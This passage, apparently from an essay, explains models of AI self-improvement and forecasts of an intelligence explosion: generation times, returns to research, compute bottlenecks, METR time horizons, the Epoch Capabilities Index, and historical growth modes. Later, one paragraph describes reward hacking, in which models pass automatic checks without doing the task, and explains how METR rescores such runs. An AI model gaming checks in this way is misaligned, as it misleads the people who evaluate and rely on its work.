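A continuous equation assumes that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, developers design and train a model before using it to develop its successor. Ord compares this to the howl from a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are often too short to hear. One cycle of AI development, whose length Ord calls the generation time, can take months.

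If the generation time never falls below some minimum, a singularity is impossible however large the improvements are, because only finitely many generations fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount to A. If the generation time does shrink, it must shrink quickly enough for the total time to be finite. Generations of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet this condition, since they add up to two years. Generations of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also keep getting shorter, but their total eventually exceeds any number of years.

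Ord proves that in this setting a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and A grows without limit. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, A grows extremely fast, but there is no singularity because the generation times have an infinite sum. A singularity does occur if the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, even if it adds only 1/n to A.

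This makes doubling times a poor guide to whether a singularity is coming. Suppose every trip takes exactly six months, and successive trips multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from 6 months to 3, then 1.5, then 0.75, as it would on a hyperbola. But the generation time never changes, so A is still finite on every date. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

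Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades to develop, and a better training method might take months. An AI can rewrite the tools around a fixed model in seconds, but that process probably runs out of improvements early. Ord therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases: exponential growth at human speed, accelerating growth while AI shortens the generation time, much faster exponential growth once the generation time can get no shorter, and finally a levelling off.

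Such a path could still be dangerously fast. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade of research at the human pace.

Some measures of AI could even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, this average becomes infinite, but the system may be no better at anything else. So whether a blow-up in A is evidence about intelligence depends on what A measures.

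### From a date to a distribution

The equation in the worked example gives a single time, 16.65 months, but research does not advance that smoothly. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a version of the loop in which improvements arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies A by the same factor, and the average rate at which improvements arrive rises as A^ε. They prove that the threshold for an explosion is still r = 1, so the randomness affects only when the explosion happens.

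Its effect on the timing depends on the size of the improvements. The table uses the same ε and initial rate of progress as the worked example, and gives times in months. The last two columns concern an observer trying to tell an explosion from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way.

| Each improvement multiplies A by | Average time to explosion | 5th to 95th percentile | Improvements the observer must see | Average time left by then |
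|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

If progress consists of many 1 percent improvements, the randomness averages out and the date is nearly fixed. With a few breakthroughs instead, the average date is later, but an early explosion is much more likely. The chance of an explosion within a year is almost zero in the top row and about 20 percent in the bottom one. Li and colleagues concede that the size of an improvement does not correspond directly to anything in the data, so nobody knows which row describes real AI research.

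The percentage uncertainty about the time remaining stays constant, so the uncertainty in calendar time shrinks as the time remaining does. Li and colleagues infer that anyone planning around such a model should watch the current doubling time rather than a date. In the version where each improvement doubles A, a response that takes twelve months has to begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95 percent chance of being ready in time. The worked example starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so even a response begun on the first day would fall short of that standard.

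#### Telling acceleration from steady growth

The number of improvements an observer needs to see depends on how much each one speeds up the next. If each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ, the observer needs roughly 3.2 / ℓ^(2/3) of them when ℓ is small. Making ℓ eight times smaller therefore requires only about four times as many observations. This makes the observer's task easier when improvements are small. They provide data quickly, and in the top row of the table the observer reaches a verdict with about 60 percent of the expected waiting time remaining. When each improvement doubles A, reaching a verdict takes 17 months on average, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

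These figures are for an ideal observer, who sees every improvement as soon as it arrives and knows both the exact initial rate and how strongly an explosion would accelerate. Li and colleagues expect that not knowing the initial rate would raise the required number by about 60 percent, though they haven't proved it. Real observers see papers and model releases instead. On 6 October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. It is not obvious how many improvements an observer should count in that release.

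#### Delays and diverted effort

Li and colleagues also model the case where a new idea helps research only after it is deployed. The AI workforce then depends on software quality a fixed time earlier, while the difficulty of new ideas depends on the latest software. With any delay, however short, the model has no singularity for any value of r. This agrees with Ord's result about generation times, although the two models differ in detail.

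Growth is still very fast with a delay. If the delay is three months and r = 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, the same kind of growth as under Ord's A·log A rule. Three months is a reasonable delay, since Exame reports that, according to Chan and colleagues, training a large model takes three months or more. The proof assumes that every improvement has to wait, so it would no longer apply if some improvements could speed up research immediately.

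A company could also deliberately slow the loop by using part of its AI workforce for other things, such as safety research. A constant share only postpones the blow-up. If the share were half, the blow-up would come after about 44 months instead of under 17. To prevent it, the share would have to grow with capability, reaching 47 percent when A has risen tenfold and 85 percent when it has risen a thousandfold. Even then, safety research might not keep up. Li and colleagues construct a case in which the singularity disappears and almost the entire workforce ends up on oversight, but oversight still falls further and further behind.

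### Estimating r

The standard model suggests a way to measure r from history. When software improves at a steady percentage rate, rising effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This requires β times the growth rate of A to equal λ times the growth rate of E, and therefore

r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research effort.

If software efficiency doubled every 10 months while research effort doubled every 14 months, r would be 1.4. This calculation does not require separate values for λ and β, which is why the data provide little information about either alone.

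In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use evidence of this kind to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI systems can do all of AI research. 董 reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* that a working paper by Chan and colleagues gives central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Li and colleagues note that the working paper builds on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

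Ho and Whitfill (2025) are themselves wary of such numbers. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they discuss estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. In each, much of the probability lies above the threshold of 1, but the range also includes values below it. The input data are also poor. For example, they measured research effort on language models by counting published papers on natural language processing, which leaves out the work in other parts of AI that language models draw on heavily.

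An omission like this makes the estimate of r too high if the uncounted effort grew faster than the counted effort, and too low if it grew more slowly. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the best way forward is to run targeted experiments rather than keep refitting the historical data.

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that gives r a 90 percent chance of lying between 0.727 and 2.094. As an illustration, Li and colleagues fit a smooth distribution to that interval and find a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait after full automation is 17.3 months, with a 15 percent chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7 percent chance that it exceeds ten. The average wait is infinite, because values of r barely above 1 produce extremely long waits. Most of the uncertainty about timing in this exercise comes from not knowing r, and very little from the randomness of individual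 discoveries.

It is also uncertain how far an explosion would go before r fell below 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, take a middle position between dismissing the idea and expecting extremely rapid and sustained gains. They describe an explosion that achieves more than three years' worth of recent AI progress through software alone. They acknowledge that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence their results.

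### Can research labour replace computing power?

The step E = kA assumes that research effort grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But AI researchers need computing power to run experiments. If a company has a million times as many researchers and the same number of chips, most of the researchers may end up waiting to use them.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research effort depends equally on labour and computing power, and AI multiplies labour by a million while computing power stays fixed. Effort rises about 250,000-fold if the elasticity is 2 and a thousandfold if it is 1. If it is 0.5, effort less than doubles, however much labour increases.

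If labour and computing power are poor substitutes, a software explosion stops almost immediately, whatever the historical value of r. The middle case is less certain. Doubling AI labour then multiplies effort by only the square root of two, which halves the effective value of r. Chan and colleagues' estimate falls from 1.386 to 0.69, well below the threshold.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that the compute bottleneck limits what digital researchers can add until they surpass the best people in research intuition, the ability to predict which experiments will work. This threshold is sensible, because a researcher who predicts results well needs fewer experiments, and good judgement is the most obvious substitute for computing power. But nobody knows how much of it AI systems would need. Past data can't easily settle the question,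 because AI companies were adding researchers and chips at the same time.

Another reply is that computing power need not stay fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors that improve one another, so that better software helps to design better hardware and vice versa. They add an economic loop: higher output pays for further research. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that an economy can already accumulate machinery by investing its output, and with AI it could accumulate labour in the same way.

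In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so r for software research alone doesn't have to exceed 1. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change the outcome if automation advances fast enough. But six years is much longer than 17 months, and the economic loop depends on factories, power stations and investors, which all have their own generation times.

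### Is the loop strong enough now?

Several economists and technologists looking at the evidence from 2026 doubt that the self-improvement loop is close to running away. Ramez Naam puts the shortfall at a factor of five to ten and argues that returns to AI research are diminishing. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also argue that returns are diminishing. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) find that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough".

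These judgements may be consistent with an r of 1.386, because r describes what would happen if AI did all the research. Today people still do much of it, and their number does not double when the software gets twice as good. Suppose research combines many tasks, AI does a share s of them, and research effort rises as A^s. Then λ becomes sλ in the growth equation, and the loop runs away only if s × r is greater than 1. With r at 1.386, AI would have to do more than 72 percent of the tasks.

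GovAI cites a figure from Anthropic, which reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Using 26 percent as the value of s is a crude reading of a company's own measure, but it gives an s × r of 0.36, which makes the loop nearly three times too weak to reach the threshold. Naam estimates a larger shortfall. Exame reports that Chan and colleagues think the explosion has not begun, though the newest systems are probably approaching the tipping point. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio* reports that they describe their evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect.

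The disagreement is therefore mostly about how the automated share and r will change. If the share kept rising as it did between March and August, it would soon pass the required 72 percent. But the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate, and Naam, Garicano and Imas would expect r to fall as the easier ideas run out. The required share also depends on r, and ranges from 53 percent at r = 1.9 to 83 percent at r = 1.2 across the central estimates that 董 reports. If r is below 1, software alone would not be enough, even with complete automation.

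## Extrapolating measured trends in AI capability

The times in the growth equations are all measured from the moment AI takes over AI research. To estimate that date, forecasters usually extend a measured trend in what AI systems can do. They mostly use two measures. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task an AI can complete. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

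### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced the idea, defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, it counts as a four-hour task.
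2. The AI model attempts each task six times, and software scores the results automatically.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

In symbols, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

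The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

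Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file:

| Model | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | November 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
| 50% horizon, in hours | 4.9 | 5.9 | 12.0 |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.7 to 10.4 | 3.3 to 13.6 | 5.3 to 60.6 |
| 80% horizon, in minutes | 49 | 66 | 70 |
| 95% confidence interval | 21 to 105 | 32 to 132 | 27 to 170 |

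In May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's 80 percent time horizon at four hours.

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. A horizon grows a little over threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and seventeenfold if it doubles every 89 days.

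METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that requires judgement.

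### How the ECI combines many tests

A single test is useful for comparing AI models for only a few years, because early models all score near zero on a hard test and later models all score near 100 percent on an easy one. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 37 benchmarks.

The statistical idea comes from exam marking. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) the researchers describe it for a mathematics index that they built to be comparable with the ECI. They assume that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

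P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73 percent chance and a model two units above has 88 percent. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once, so Epoch AI can compare an old model with a new one even if they have few tests in common.

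The zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them for the mathematics index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. On the ECI's scale, the gap between the two models amounts to a little over 17 points a year. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles about every three and a half months, close to METR's own result.

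Both measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where AI companies have concentrated their efforts, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The results also depend on the choice of tests. Todd reports outside estimates that put Claude Mythos Preview at about 161 on the ECI, roughly on trend, though Anthropic's internal version of the index showed six months of progress in two. Naam cites METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that the internal version rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* described OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, as level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI.

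### From twelve hours to a working year

Suppose we want to know when the 50 percent horizon will reach 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so the horizon has to grow 167-fold, which takes 7.4 doublings. Reaching 2,000 hours from the same model's 80 percent horizon of 70 minutes takes 10.7 doublings.

| Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches 2,000 hours | 80% horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
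|---|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2027 | September 2028 |
| 4 months | July 2028 | September 2029 |
| 7 months | May 2030 | May 2032 |

The projected date depends less on the starting value than on the doubling time. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At 89 days per doubling, the low end moves the date from November 2027 to March 2028, and the high end moves it to spring 2027. Lengthening the doubling time from 89 days to seven months delays the date by two and a half years.

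Errors in the human times also do limited harm to the extrapolation. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, which is only 1.2 doublings, or three and a half months at the fast rate. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort the doubling time.

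Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily again. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Crossing this flat stretch may explain some of the rapid growth in time horizons up to the 110 minutes of OpenAI's o3. The next tenfold increases will not be made easier in this way unless difficulty also levels off for tasks longer than anyone has tested.

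### What the calculation omits

A manager would not delegate a year's work with only a 50 percent chance of success. Opus 4.6's time horizon is ten times shorter at an 80 percent success rate than at 50 percent. Drawing METR's curve through those two values and extending it to 99 percent gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. This estimate is not very reliable, since METR says that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, but it illustrates how slowly reliability improves as tasks get shorter.

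METR's tasks also come with complete instructions and clear criteria that software can check, which most jobs lack. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when its researchers judged the work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

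Time horizons measured on work inside AI companies are much shorter than those estimated from benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The agents' 50 percent time horizon on this work was therefore a few hours at most, eight months after a model reached 12 hours on METR's tasks. Naam finds a far larger gap at 80 percent success. He puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks, and nine minutes at Google, while estimates based on the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

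Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each project. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. The rest probably reflects how varied real research is. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run its models. If the kind of task matters more than its length, agents are only slightly more likely to succeed at shorter tasks, and the 80 percent horizon is therefore very low.

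Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But OpenAI's agents are getting better at long research tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. In March they completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long. The task length at which they succeed about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months.

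METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined work outside software, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends there but very different absolute horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so different kinds of work would reach a year-long horizon at different dates.

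A test also stops working when models pass nearly all of it. Todd gives the longest task in the suite METR used in early 2026 as 30 hours, half the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond the data, and small changes in the results can move the estimate a long way. Much longer tasks would help, but a 2,000-hour task would take a human tester a year and would have to be one coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and much of what people do in a year may also consist of shorter, separate tasks.

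Models sometimes satisfy the automatic check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses software and human reviewers to search for such runs and rescores them where necessary. The measured time horizon therefore depends on what the reviewers catch and what they count as cheating, especially for a model whose horizon is near the top of the suite's range, where the estimate rests on a few long tasks.

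### Has progress accelerated?

Whether to use seven months or 89 days depends on whether progress sped up. Epoch AI tested this in April 2026 on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent horizon, the mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning problems. A straight line in the logarithm of the horizon means that the horizon itself is growing exponentially.

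For each measure the researchers fitted eight candidates:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) and one for all others
- a line with at most one bend, if the data called for it
- four curves that steepen at different rates
- a hyperbola

A curve with more parameters can always fit past data more closely, so Epoch AI judged the candidate curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For the METR series, for example, it fitted the curves to data on AI models released up to January 2024 and measured each curve's error in predicting the later ones. Then it added one more data point, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the series. The researchers had decided in advance to compare errors over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways and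 checked whether removing an observation would change which curve predicted best.

Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the four measures. For these, the pair of lines predicted best, showing a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by progress two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change with much confidence.

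A self-reinforcing loop should make progress speed up continuously. A jump followed by a steeper line looks more like the effect of a new training method, and reasoning models were trained with more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program rewards correct answers. But on any one measure, several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The test supports an acceleration in programming and mathematics after 2024, but it does not show that progress will keep speeding up.

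Changes over a few months are even harder to detect. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable.

### The S-curve objection

Exponential trends eventually become S-curves because nothing grows forever. People often raise this point in reply to exponential charts, but it is hard to use in a forecast. METR does not fit an S-curve to its data because it sees no slowdown yet, and without one, small changes in the data cause large changes in the estimated ceiling.

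The logistic example from the first section shows why. With its ceiling of 1,000, it reached 182 after ten years. Raising the ceiling tenfold, to 10,000, would have increased that value by only 9 percent, to 198. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, which has an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) collects cases in which forecasters predicted too early that a trend would slow. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. Official forecasters predicted year after year that solar power installations would flatten. Early in 2026, a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's data and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released was well above their curve.

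METR's 80 percent figures for the same months were easy to misread. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon more than doubled, but the 80 percent horizon rose only from 49 minutes to 70. Readers of *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, wondered whether progress had returned to its slower pace. Claude Mythos Preview then reached an 80 percent horizon of four hours, more than three times the figure for a model released two months earlier. One model cannot establish a new trend, but with this result the apparent slowdown disappeared.

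#### A rule of thumb for ignorance

Alexander says the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what produces it. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate when cases will peak. He recommends that forecasters who know nothing about the cause use Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. He dates the AI trend from 2019, so he expects it to last about seven more years and gives a 22 percent chance that it ends within two.

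The 22 percent requires an assumption about how the lifetimes of trends are distributed. Alexander assumes a Pareto distribution, and admits that he does not know what this means in the case of AI. In the version that yields his figure, a trend of age t lasts at least s more years with probability

t / (t + s)

For a trend that has lasted t = 7 years, the probability that it lasts at least s = 2 more is 7/9, or 78 percent. The median remaining life is then seven years, and the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. Under a Pareto distribution with an average remaining life of seven years, the chance that the trend ends within two years rises from 22 to 40 percent.

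The choice of trend matters even more. AI has improved rapidly since 2019, but the 89-day doubling time dates only from 2024. That trend was about two years old when Opus 4.6 came out. Under the rule, it therefore had an even chance of ending within the next two years, and only a slightly better than even chance of lasting the 22 months needed to reach a working year. The trend would also count as ended if progress sped up.

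The rule can fail badly. By 1960, world population had followed von Foerster's hyperbola for almost two thousand years, so under the rule, the trend had less than a 0.2 percent chance of ending within three years, but the growth rate peaked in 1963.

### Does a trend need a theory?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, disputes the idea that extending a trend is purely empirical. In his dialogue, a spokesman for a Ponzi scheme points out that every past investor who withdrew after two years got back 144 percent of their money. He concludes that new investors will get the same, and dismisses any doubt as mere theory. The Epistemologist answers that past and future payments are different facts, and only a theory can connect them. The fund may invest wisely, or it may pay old investors with new investors' money, and since past payments fit both theories perfectly,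 they can't be used to tell which is right.

Another character, a scientist, suggests extrapolating only within the context of the original observations. The Epistemologist replies that choosing the context also requires a theory, since a fraud pays out in one phase and not in another. We have to ask which explanation is more likely given everything else we know about the world. So for Yudkowsky, a long run of data adds little unless we have reason to think that whatever produced it will persist.

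A good argument for extrapolating trends is that people who reason from causes have often predicted slowdowns that did not come. Transistor counts, for example, kept doubling despite the fall in research productivity that Thorstad describes. Analysts can usually name only some of the causes at work. When one method stops yielding gains, competition pushes engineers to look for another, and nobody can list methods that have not been invented yet.

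Extrapolation looks more reliable than it is because we remember the trends that continued. Anyone who extrapolated Spain's economic growth from before 2008 would have been badly wrong about the next decade. Von Foerster and his colleagues had a plausible mechanism for their curve and were still wrong, so having a theory doesn't guarantee that a trend will continue.

Simple extrapolation can also underestimate the pace of progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the horizon of models that must answer without writing out any reasoning. The same group's earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and the group expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was already about 15 to 40 minutes, though this estimate is rough because few of the test tasks were hard enough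 to challenge the model.

The further an extrapolation goes, the more theory it needs. Over six months, extending the recent trend is hard to beat. Epoch AI's comparison covered forecasts of at most a year, but even on the fastest projection, AI will need almost two years to reach tasks that take a person a working year. Over two years, the cause of the trend matters, and people who accept the same data explain it differently.

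*METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast trend to reinforcement learning. Companies could scale up reinforcement learning quickly while it used little of their computing power, but they can no longer multiply it tenfold once it takes up a large share. The essay therefore predicts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. METR's results did not show that slowdown by November, though the prediction allows another year for it.

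Todd reports the opposite view, that horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that can plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. One of his readers objected that junior programmers who handle multi-week tasks well can't necessarily lead a project that lasts years. This is a fair objection to treating length as the only obstacle, but an AI may acquire skills in a different order from a person.

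If spending on chips is the main cause of the trend, we can infer little about when it will end from how long it has lasted. *METR Time Horizons* projects that the rapid growth in spending will stop soon after 2030, because continuing it would cost trillions of dollars. The 50 percent horizon would pass a working year well before then if it doubled every four months, but only around then if it doubled every seven.

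## Starting probabilities and the chance that the argument is wrong

Two people can accept every measurement of AI progress and still disagree about whether a singularity is coming, because they started with different views of how likely one was. A prior is the probability a person assigns before weighing the specific evidence. When an event has many precedents, its past frequency makes a good prior. An insurer, for example, can use records of past fires to estimate the chance that a house will burn down this year, without inspecting the wiring. But nobody has a record of past intelligence explosions, so a prior for one has to come from cases that resemble it in some way, and people disagree about which cases do.

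### Inside and outside views

A forecaster can take an inside view, working from the plan, the obstacles and the likely order of events in the case itself, or an outside view, mostly setting these details aside and looking at how similar cases turned out. The economist Robin Hanson took the distinction from a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. In his June 2008 blog post *Outside View of Singularity*, he complained that almost everyone who wrote about the singularity took the inside view, and that people who reason about details forget how quickly errors add up.

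That November he began a long public debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both men thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

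Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world economy. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart's team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in San Francisco. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones, and he asked why a small team of AIs should do better. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak because a better mouse does little to improve the mind that designs the next one, while an AI could work on the mind itself.

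Yudkowsky thought the outside view worked best for problems that resemble many earlier ones and tempt people into optimism, such as estimating when a project will finish. For a moon rocket, whose parts engineers understand precisely, he thought a detailed calculation worked better. When the underlying causes change, he thought both methods fail and the best anyone can do is a "weak inside view", which gives only loose conclusions about direction. For example, he accepted extending Moore's Law, the steady doubling of transistor counts, from 2008 to 2015, but objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligence, because the trend had always depended on engineers who think at human speed. If minds a million times faster did the engineering, he thought progress should speed up, but he would not say by how much.

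This conclusion is hard to dispute, but it is only about direction, so it cannot show that there would be runaway growth. Researchers working a million times faster would accelerate progress at first whether the returns ratio r was above or below 1.

### The choice of reference class

Hanson's outside view compares AI with the great accelerations in economic history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a few periods of exponential growth. In the version he preferred there are three:

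| Growth mode | Doubling time | Starts to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The farming economy grew about 246 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 144 times as fast as the farming economy. Hanson also compared hunting with the earlier growth of animal brains, which doubled in size roughly every 34 million years, and found a factor of about 152. If the next transition multiplies the growth rate by one of these three factors, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

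Those figures are less precise than they look. A version with four periods fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7, but it puts the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an announcement of the work, gave a range of one month to four years, while the abstract of Hanson's later version gives a doubling time of days. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson puts the industrial doubling time at about 15 years, only 60 times as fast as farming. Another speed-up of that size would cut the doubling time to three months.

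Hanson tested both versions on data up to 1900. The four-period version predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only a 22-fold increase, because it placed the full transition to industry around 2060. The four-period version's result is respectable, but the test covered growth within the industrial period rather than the arrival of a new one. The preferred version has also done poorly since. It predicted that the economy would be doubling about every 13 years in the 2010s, on the way to doubling every 6.3 years. Open Philanthropy reports that output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

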